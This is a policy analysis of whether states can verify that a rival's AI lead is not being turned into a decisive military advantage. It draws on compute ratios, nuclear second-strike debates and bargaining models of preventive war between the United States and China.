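# Can states verify that a rival's AI lead is not being turned into a decisive military advantage?

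## The fear, and the claims that would have to be verified

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI). China, its closest rival, trails by some months in the quality of its best systems and by a much wider margin in the computing power used to build and run them. Armed forces in both countries want the technology. China's government has to judge what the United States will be able to do with its lead some years from now, without access to American laboratories. American officials have no access to Chinese laboratories either. The two governments have held official talks on AI, but neither admits the other's inspectors to its data centres or military programmes.

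In this report, the leader is whichever state is ahead in AI, and the laggard is the rival falling behind it. The laggard fears that AI will eventually give the leader weapons, cyber-attacks or defences good enough to let it dictate terms. It may therefore race to catch up and neglect safety. It may also consider preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an enemy attack that seems about to happen. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that a government might accept even a risk of nuclear escalation if it thought its survival was at stake.

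The leader also has a reason to calm that fear. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cite the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who remarked in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may do well to give it up, if it can find a way, so that a desperate enemy does not strike first. Finding a way is hard because the leader would have to show the laggard evidence that the laggard would believe.

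### What the leader is ahead in

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, computers use data to adjust the weights step by step until the model handles text, code or images well. Developers then usually fine-tune the model with smaller rounds of training that shape how it behaves. Running the finished model is called inference. All of this depends on data, algorithms and compute, which means either the processing that AI chips do or the stock of chips itself.

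Training takes many chips because a model has so many weights and the computer must adjust them so many times. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips needed to train OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. A single chip would need about two thousand years to do what 25,000 chips do in a month. Ordinary processors would be far slower, which is why developers buy chips designed for AI. Inference takes little computing for one answer but a lot in total, since a popular model serves many users at once and may work for hours on a single task. Copying a finished model takes almost no computing. Harack and colleagues note that anyone can modify a published large model and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware, for thousands of dollars.

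AI models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same model can serve a bank, a biology laboratory and an air force. The research group Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, to attack the Firefox web browser. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, by reasoning backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A browser company needs that skill to find its own flaws, and an intelligence service could use it to break into other people's computers.

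Companies build the leading American models, but a rival that is behind may not care much about the difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest point to the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. They also note that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Chinese observers can also look to the companies' own statements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged policymakers to secure for democracies "a commanding lead in model intelligence, adoption, and global distribution" by 2028, partly through tighter controls on the chips that Chinese laboratories can obtain. The proposal concerns competition between political systems and contains no threat of attack, but an official in Beijing could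 still take it as a statement of purpose.

### Advantage, verification and reassurance

A decisive military advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on a rival without fear of unacceptable retaliation. Many papers instead use "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define more broadly as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Under either definition, the hardest condition to meet is avoiding unacceptable retaliation. A lagging state with nuclear weapons could lose every conventional battle and still destroy cities, so the leader would need to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can make this possible, and strategists disagree about it. But a lagging state's government only has to think the outcome possible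 and the stakes enormous to become afraid.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a rival does. States do much of it alone, through spying and through satellites, radar and other remote sensors that arms controllers call national technical means. Verification means using that information to judge whether a claim is true or a commitment is being kept, early enough to respond if not. For example, a state that photographs a data centre is monitoring it, and a state that uses the photograph, electricity records and an inspector's visit to establish that the site holds no more chips than its owner declared is verifying the declaration. Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes: catching violations, deterring them by making discovery likely, and letting a state that keeps its word prove it in an official and continuing way. The third matters most to a worried state that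 is behind in AI and to a leading state that is honest.

Both states would want verification to reassure the laggard enough about the leader's threat to its survival that neither a reckless race nor an attack looks like the safer course. This does not require certainty. Patell and Guest observe that a real laggard will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy a rival's independence. Evidence that shifts any one of these beliefs a little may be enough to keep the laggard from going to war. The evidence also does not have to hold forever if the laggard expects to catch up.

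Verification can succeed without reassuring a rival. An inspector might prove that the leader had declared every chip, and the rival might still be frightened by how many there were. The leader may also refuse the inspections needed, because access that proves compliance can reveal military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and give chip locations as one example. A complete list of sites would help an inspector confirm a declaration, but it would also give an enemy a list of targets.

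### Four claims a laggard would want checked

The claim "We are not seeking a decisive military advantage" is too broad for inspectors to test, so it has to be broken into more specific claims. A lagging state would want to know how much compute the leader has, what the leader uses it for, what the resulting models can do, and what the leader's armed forces do with those models and intend to do. The leader's answers are the four claims that would have to be verified.

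The compute claim states how many AI chips the leader controls, of what type and where. Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical, expensive, made in factories and dependent on electricity. But a chip's location is a poor guide to who controls it. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent American chips in data centres in third countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the US Commerce Department rule that closed this route. An accurate count would have to include compute that a state rents abroad and exclude compute that it hosts for foreigners.

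The use claim concerns what the chips are doing: training a new model, answering customers' questions, or running simulations for a weapons laboratory. Outside observers can learn almost nothing about this. Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, and other sources may suggest which chips it holds, but Harack and colleagues stress that computation is universal and fungible. Any suitable machine can do the work, and nothing visible from orbit distinguishes one job from another. A developer can also divide one training run among several sites. The leader could therefore declare every chip honestly, and the laggard would still not know whether a tenth of them were training a model for cyber-attack.

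In the capability claim, the leader states what its finished models can and cannot do, for example that none can break into a military command network without human help. Testers check such statements with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A result applies only to the version tested. Further fine-tuning may change the model, and the leader may have a stronger one that it did not submit.

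The intent claim covers what the leading state's armed forces do with the models and what its government intends to do with them later. Some of this leaves evidence, such as contracts, exercises and weapons in the field, but there are only modest prospects for verifying even that part. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

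The compute, use and capability claims concern chips, computations and models that exist when the inspector arrives, however hard they are to examine. The intent claim concerns future decisions, which no instrument can record, and some of the people who will make them may not yet hold office. A government cannot use a capability it lacks, so if inspection showed that the leader was far from any decisive capability, its intentions would matter less for the time being. If inspection showed that the leader was close to one, the laggard would have little besides the intent claim to rely on.

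### Why an absence is hard to prove

Each of the four claims contains a denial: the leader has no other chips, runs no other training, holds no stronger model and plans no attack. Such denials are much harder to prove than assertions. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. To prove that it has no secret programme, it can open one laboratory after another, but the inspector learns only about the laboratories visited. Harack and colleagues argue that a government can give a credible account of what a given research team does, but will struggle to show that no other team exists. An honest leader and one hiding a programme could therefore produce equally clean records for every site on the list.

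Inspectors have partial remedies. They start with declarations of sites and stocks, which they can check for false entries. They also look for omissions, using intelligence and inconsistencies in the records. If a programme needs an input that exists in a known and limited quantity, inspectors can also track that input, since every unit the leader accounts for is one that a secret programme cannot have. Harack and colleagues see compute as an input of this kind.

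Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 cites an estimate of American chip production for the year equal to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. If inspectors could trace 99 percent of them, about 69,000 would remain untraced, nearly three times the number of chips that trained GPT-4, and each of them more powerful. Developers now train frontier models on far more chips than that, so the untraced chips would not support a full rival to the leader's public programme. But they might support something dangerous, especially if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors know the total. A hidden chip factory would make that total too low, although a state that puts money and engineers into its known factories has fewer of both left for a secret one.

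### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

Estimates consistently show a large American lead in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The technology writer Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and expects a ratio of six or seven in 2027, or twelve if Washington strictly enforces its export controls. Its scenarios for 2030 range from three to seventeen, depending on American policy and how quickly China's chip production grows.

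The Hudson Institute testimony gives a much starker comparison: Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. That figure measures one year's output from one Chinese company. The other ratios are smaller because China also has chips that it imported, rented or smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls. The United States lost track of many of these chips even though it designed them and wrote the rules on their sale. A state that trails in AI would start with far less information if it tried to count the leader's chips.

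The ratio matters to a military planner because compute determines how many copies of a model a state can run at once. Parrack argues that the same nine-to-one ratio would give the United States about nine times as many AI workers, for the economy and if necessary for the armed forces, even if American and Chinese models were equally good. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each spent half a unit on research, China would have half a unit left for running models and the United States eight and a half, or seventeen times as much. Parrack offers this calculation to reassure Americans who worry about slowing down, but it is also a reason for alarm in Beijing.

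The gap between the models is narrower, and its size depends on the measure. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, Brookings at several months or more, and a Mozilla study, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, at four months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives the gap in performance instead, at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. China compares less well on cyber-attack skill, which is closer to a military concern. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. In July, Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported a British and American study in which the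 Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models.

Whether the US lead over China is growing or shrinking is also uncertain. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese laboratories gaining ground by using their chips more efficiently, although US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. By late November, after Washington had tightened its controls and moved against that practice, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. All these comparisons rest on models that outsiders have been able to test, so they leave out any model that a laboratory keeps for its own use or its government's.

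## Theory: could an AI lead become decisive, and would it show?

An American lead of some months in AI models and about seven to one in compute endangers China's survival only if the United States can use it to escape nuclear retaliation or make retaliation irrelevant. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks that keep changing position, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

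Analysts have proposed five ways in which AI could undo this protection or get around it. The leader might find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It might build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back, or break into the networks the rival's government would use to order a launch. Automated research might produce a weapon that nobody has imagined. Or the leader's economy might grow so much faster that the rival could no longer compete in any field. Analysts disagree about all five, and their disagreements often concern submarines, rockets and factories more than AI.

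### The argument that a lead could be decisive

The argument that an AI lead could become decisive starts with AI that does AI research. Once a laboratory can hand most of its research to its own models, each improvement speeds up the next. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people) says a small lead could then grow rapidly, because chip production and algorithms can both still improve a great deal. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that such a lead could bring military dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. In *Superintelligence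 Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with a monopoly on superintelligent AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and they propose threats of sabotage to prevent such a monopoly.

In the past, military technology changed slowly enough for rivals to protect themselves. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had fielded intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and that threat would have tempted Moscow to strike first. Automated military research could open gaps of that size. A thought experiment from OpenAI supposes that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made a century of progress at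 the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would be out of date before its first patrol.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent version of the argument. An attacker would have to stop the victim from launching when it detected the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost has been the main obstacle, and thinks AI could cut the price of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

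Pimpale's measure is the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel a weapon the other side buys. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The missile's owner can always add another for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop it. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would win the competition instead. As evidence that such savings are possible, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and most of that pays for desk work.

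These figures support only part of the claim. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving, whereas a tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. The company accounts alone do not support even a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free and other costs stayed the same, the companies' total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale expects this too, noting that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

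Pimpale argues that cheaper hardware could let the leader launch a large fleet of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and mobile launchers. Laser satellites could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target missiles that survived the attack. Pimpale also expects missiles accurate to within a few metres to carry much smaller warheads, with little fallout. A strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral objections to ordering it.

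### The argument that retaliation would survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the opposing case in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He starts from Schelling's observation that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but with them it can deter an invasion by itself. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield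 can still raise its bid. Better drones, targeting or factories therefore do not give the leader dominance unless it can also disarm its rival or block a nuclear attack almost perfectly.

Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike is unlikely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together and nobody could test the whole operation in the real world. He contrasts it with running a national air traffic system, which operators can observe and correct every day. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time, if its misses were independent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about 99.99 percent reliability against each one. It would also have to trust those percentages, which could come only from simulations and partial tests.

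In a March 2026 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could help an attacker find a rival's nuclear weapons. Those on submarines are the hardest to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. The rival could respond by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping the real ones in waters it can defend. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and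 had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Winter-Levy says that even then the United States could not have carried out a splendid first strike, one that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate.

AI may do better against mobile launchers. American satellites and listening posts probably already collect more data than analysts can read, and AI is good at picking a truck out of many images. But even a state with weaker AI than the leader's can hide its launchers under netting, build dummies, or drive them faster and at night.

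Missile defence has to stop warheads travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, within roughly half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system costing $3.5 trillion over twenty years that might block North Korea's missiles but could not block Russia's. Decoys often cost much less than interceptors, and some missiles change course in flight. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that worry about American missile defences contributed to the project. He adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory in advance, as smugglers already do with drugs.

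Winter-Levy and Lalwani find cyber-attack the most uncertain route. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy thinks such networks almost certainly contain flaws. An intruder might delay a launch order long enough for other weapons to strike. But the attacker would have to develop its malware on a model of a network it knows poorly, because testing it on the real one could look like the start of a war. Fearon proposes isolating command networks more strictly and sending orders using randomised codes on paper. Some states have also prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically.

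Fearon is less sure about conventional war. He thinks a state's forces could gain a great deal in the short run if AI let the state clear every foreign intrusion from its own networks and disable its rival's, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

Nobody can rule out an unimagined weapon, so Fearon asks what even a superintelligent AI could not do. He argues that it could not break the laws of physics, predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, or precisely forecast a war that depends on countless small events. A brilliant design would still need factories, training and agreement among many people with conflicting interests. Fearon concedes he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks the country would then probably have several worse problems than nuclear weapons.

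Nuclear weapons also limit how far economic growth lets one state coerce another. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can do little to force its government to act against interests it cares about. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a manuscript unpublished when they wrote, also concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely because it would require so many demanding technical conditions.

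### How much retaliation a leader would accept

These arguments are strongest against a perfect first strike, but a state might settle for a partial one. Many academic theorists hold that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long preferred damage limitation, a policy based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Its supporters also think that a partial ability to disarm a rival makes American threats more believable.

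If a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, 15 survive. If the attacker's defences stop four out of five of those, three get through. Winter-Levy doubts that leaders would accept such a gamble, and the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union. But a Chinese planner also has to think about future presidents, and could decide that China's threat to retaliate had weakened even though the United States was far from being able to carry out a perfect strike.

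The sceptics also assume that threatened states have time to respond. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on when advanced AI arrives, but new submarines, decoys and torpedoes take years to produce. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. Lalwani says that a very fast improvement in AI could change the calculation about deterrence. Adapting can also make an accidental launch more likely, for example when a government makes its arsenal harder to destroy by dispersing its launchers and letting junior officers fire them.

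### Which preparations a rival could see

A lagging state could use its time only if it noticed what the leader was doing. Most methods of defeating a nuclear arsenal require large objects at sea, on land or in orbit, though every method also relies partly on software. The table lists what satellites, sensors and public records might reveal, and what would probably stay hidden.

| Route | Probably visible | Probably hidden |
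|---|---|---|
| Finding and destroying submarines | Radar satellites, seabed sensors, fleets of underwater drones, large naval exercises | Software that extracts more from existing sensors, and how well it works |
| Destroying launchers and silos | New satellites, more missiles, flight tests, dispersal of forces | Software that finds launchers in images already collected, target lists |
| Missile defence | Interceptors, radars, rocket launches, interception tests | Software that separates warheads from decoys, and its true success rate |
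| Cyber-attack on command networks | Very little before the attack, apart from intrusions that the victim detects | Unpatched flaws, existing access to networks, the skill of unreleased models |
| New weapons from automated research | Factories, test sites and unusual purchases, if the weapon needs them | Designs, simulations and laboratory results |
| Economic growth | Power stations, factories, trade and output | The share of output that goes to secret military work |

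Winter-Levy draws the same distinction. Other states would see an ocean filling with sensors or a large missile shield under construction, and would have time to respond. They might not see the United States start to process its existing intelligence much better. This is a particular concern for mobile launchers, because much of the data and the accurate missiles needed to target them already exist. A sudden improvement in software could therefore matter a great deal, and a rival watching for new hardware would miss it.

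Monitoring weapons works best for missile defence, because tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors would be impossible to hide. It also gives the lagging state information that a chip count cannot. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that makes cheap attack drones more accurate can matter more strategically than a far more powerful general model used for harmless work. An inspector counting chips could miss the drone model, but a military attaché might notice the drones.

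Cyber-attack is the hardest case for this approach. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks what materials each route to such an advantage requires, and observes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium while cyberweapons need only a computer. Outsiders may also misjudge the models they can examine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could look at the same models and reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

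### How fast a lead might grow

The newest forecasts leave less time than most earlier ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, starts from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's current progress is about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In their forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4 percent even under their most aggressive model.

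The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several rougher extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and the forecasters warn that their quick analysis may contain errors.

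An earlier survey gave a much later date. In 2023, according to Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 leading experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks within a decade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test of a forecast about the 2040s, but the results are good reason to plan for the earlier dates.

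A difference in research speed can turn a modest lead into a large one. If American laboratories kept progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate while Chinese laboratories stayed at the old rate, a six-month American lead would grow to about fourteen months in a year. It would grow faster if the American rate kept rising, and more slowly if Chinese laboratories sped up their own research with AI. Espionage could shrink the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. Stolen weights would not close the gap in compute, so the United States could still run many more copies.

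Military power would grow more slowly than AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before armed forces can use them. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation until 2028, and the large cost reductions Pimpale projects would come in the mid-2030s. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a lagging state would probably have years to watch a missile shield or an ocean surveillance network take shape. The American lead in cyber-attack already looks wide, and a rival might have only weeks to notice a new skill there, because a model can start searching for flaws as soon as it is trained.

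## Theory: why a state that is falling behind might attack, and what information can change

A government that thinks a rival's lead is becoming dangerous can race to catch up, accept worse terms, or attack while it still has a fair chance of winning. Attacking is the hardest choice to explain, because war damages both sides and they could settle the dispute without it. Political scientists have studied for three decades why states sometimes fail to settle, and their answers indicate how much inspections could reassure a state that is behind in AI.

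### Why war needs explaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the modern form of the puzzle of why rational states fight costly wars. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory or influence over a region. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 0.1. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives each state between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than a war would. The same is true of unequal states. If one would win nine times out of ten, it expects 0.8 from fighting and its rival expects nothing, so both should prefer a deal that gives the weaker state 0.1. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show what stopped them from making a deal.

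Fearon finds two convincing explanations. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead its rival about them. Suppose the leader has secretly developed a cyberweapon that raises its chance of victory from 50 to 80 percent. It now expects 0.7 from a war, while the laggard, unaware of the weapon, still expects 0.4. Together these exceed the value of the prize, so no division satisfies both. The leader could solve the problem by revealing the weapon, but the laggard would then repair the flaws that the weapon exploits.

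Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. It had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its army had improved, while the Tsar's government believed that Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct this belief, because Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. He also proves, for a simple bargaining game, that announcements that carry no penalty change neither the demands that states make nor the risk of war, since strong and weak states would all announce whatever helped them most. A leading state's assurance that its AI is harmless is equally uninformative unless somebody can check it.

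The second explanation is the commitment problem. Two governments may agree completely about their current strength and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will have reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it. Some scholars add a third explanation, that certain prizes cannot be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction. They would fight only because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

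### How a shift in power leads to war

Preventive war is the commitment problem that matters most for AI. Suppose the two states divide the prize again in every period, such as a year. The laggard would win a war with probability p, and a war would reduce its income by d in every later period. It values income in the next period at a fraction δ (delta) of income now. With δ = 0.9, an income of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

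Let p be 0.5 and d be 0.1. If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.4 in every period, worth 4 in total. Now suppose that, starting next year, the leader's AI will permanently cut the laggard's chance of winning to 0.1. A war would then bring the laggard 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it would have no reason to fight even if the leader left it with nothing. To prevent an attack today, the leader can concede at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Because 4 is more than 1, the laggard attacks. The leader would promise it a larger share of later prizes, but both know that the leader would have no reason to keep the promise.

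If no shift is coming, waiting is worth up to 1 this year plus 0.9 × 4 afterwards, or 4.6 in total. The two states can then find a deal that both prefer to war. If the laggard is unsure and thinks the shift has a probability q, waiting is worth at most 4.6 − 3.6q. That is less than 4 when q is greater than one in six. For any set of numbers, the laggard attacks when

p − d > (1 − δ) + δ × (the expected value of p − d in the next period).

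The left side is the payoff from war in each period. On the right, (1 − δ) is the value of receiving the whole prize once, spread over all periods, and the rest is what the laggard can expect after that. This assumes that the laggard learns next year whether the shift has happened, and that if it hasn't happened by then, it never will.

Powell shows more generally that war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two states together would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the laggard's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, the leader could keep the peace by giving up 85 percent of the prize in the first year and less in later years. The total loss of power is the same as before, but no single drop is too large for the leader to compensate for at once. If AI research speeds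 itself up, as some forecasters expect, the drop would be more sudden.

Fearon points out that a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. The laggard in this example has that fear even though it does not expect an invasion. It does not have to think its rival greedy or dishonest, because any government in the leader's position would be tempted to use its new bargaining power. Even if the leader proved that it had no plans to attack, the laggard would still have this reason to fight. Evidence that the shift in power is not coming, or that the leader has made itself unable to exploit it, would reassure the laggard more.

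### What inspections would change

Inspections can change the laggard's estimate of q. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a decisive shift at 30 percent. Without better information it attacks, because 30 percent is above the one-in-six threshold. If perfect inspections could settle the question, it would attack only in the three cases out of ten in which the shift was coming, and the inspections would prevent war in the other seven.

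Now suppose the laggard initially sees a 10 percent chance of a coming shift. Without inspections, it stays at peace. With perfect inspections, it discovers a coming shift one time in ten and attacks, so the inspections cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. Verification therefore helps most when the laggard fears a shift that is not coming, and is most dangerous when a shift is coming that the laggard does not expect.

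Powell gives a historical example of information that led to war. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders grew more confident that they could not satisfy him on acceptable terms, and they decided to fight. Most models of war through private information instead assume that the two sides would settle if they knew everything about each other.

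Real inspections would be imperfect. Suppose that they never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a hidden programme. The more suspicious the laggard is at the start, the more reliable they must be. If it gives the shift a 30 percent chance, a clean report will bring its estimate below one in six as long as inspectors would catch just over half of hidden programmes. If it starts at 50 percent, they would have to catch more than 80 percent, and if it starts at 90 percent, about 98 percent. Inspections that reassure a mildly worried government could therefore fail to reassure a frightened one, which is a reason to set them up before suspicion grows.

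The leader also chooses whether to admit inspectors. A refusal should make the laggard somewhat more suspicious, but it does not prove that the leader is seeking a decisive military advantage, because a leader that is not seeking one may still refuse in order to protect other secrets. Without that motive, every such leader would admit inspectors, and only leaders seeking an advantage would refuse.

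### What the model leaves out

The threshold of one in six depends on the numbers chosen, and small changes move it a long way.

| Change to the example | The laggard attacks if it thinks the shift is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 17 percent |
| Better information about targets raises its chance of winning now from 50 to 60 percent | 11 percent |
| War costs it 0.3 in every period instead of 0.1 | 44 percent |
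| War costs it 0.4 or more in every period | It never attacks |
| It can claim everything that both states save by not fighting | 67 percent |

The second row shows how the transparency-security trade-off could make war more likely, since a declaration that reassures the laggard may also help it target an attack. The last row concerns bargaining power. The example follows Fearon in letting the stronger state dictate terms after the shift. Powell instead lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps more of the prize and has less reason to fight.

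The rows on cost suggest why nuclear weapons matter so much. A war that left the laggard in ruins would cost it far more than 0.4 in every period, so on these numbers it would never start one. Nuclear weapons also protect it after the shift, so its bargaining position falls by less than p does. The dangerous case is a lead that seems likely to remove that protection, because the laggard then has more to lose by waiting. It would also still have its nuclear weapons when it attacked, which might make it more confident that the leader would limit its response.

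Victory is also final in the model. In practice, an attack on data centres or chip factories might only delay the leader by a year or two, and the laggard would suffer the losses of war and then face the same shift with an angrier rival. The shift may also be temporary, and a laggard that expects to copy the leader's methods within months has much less to fear than one that expects to stay behind permanently.

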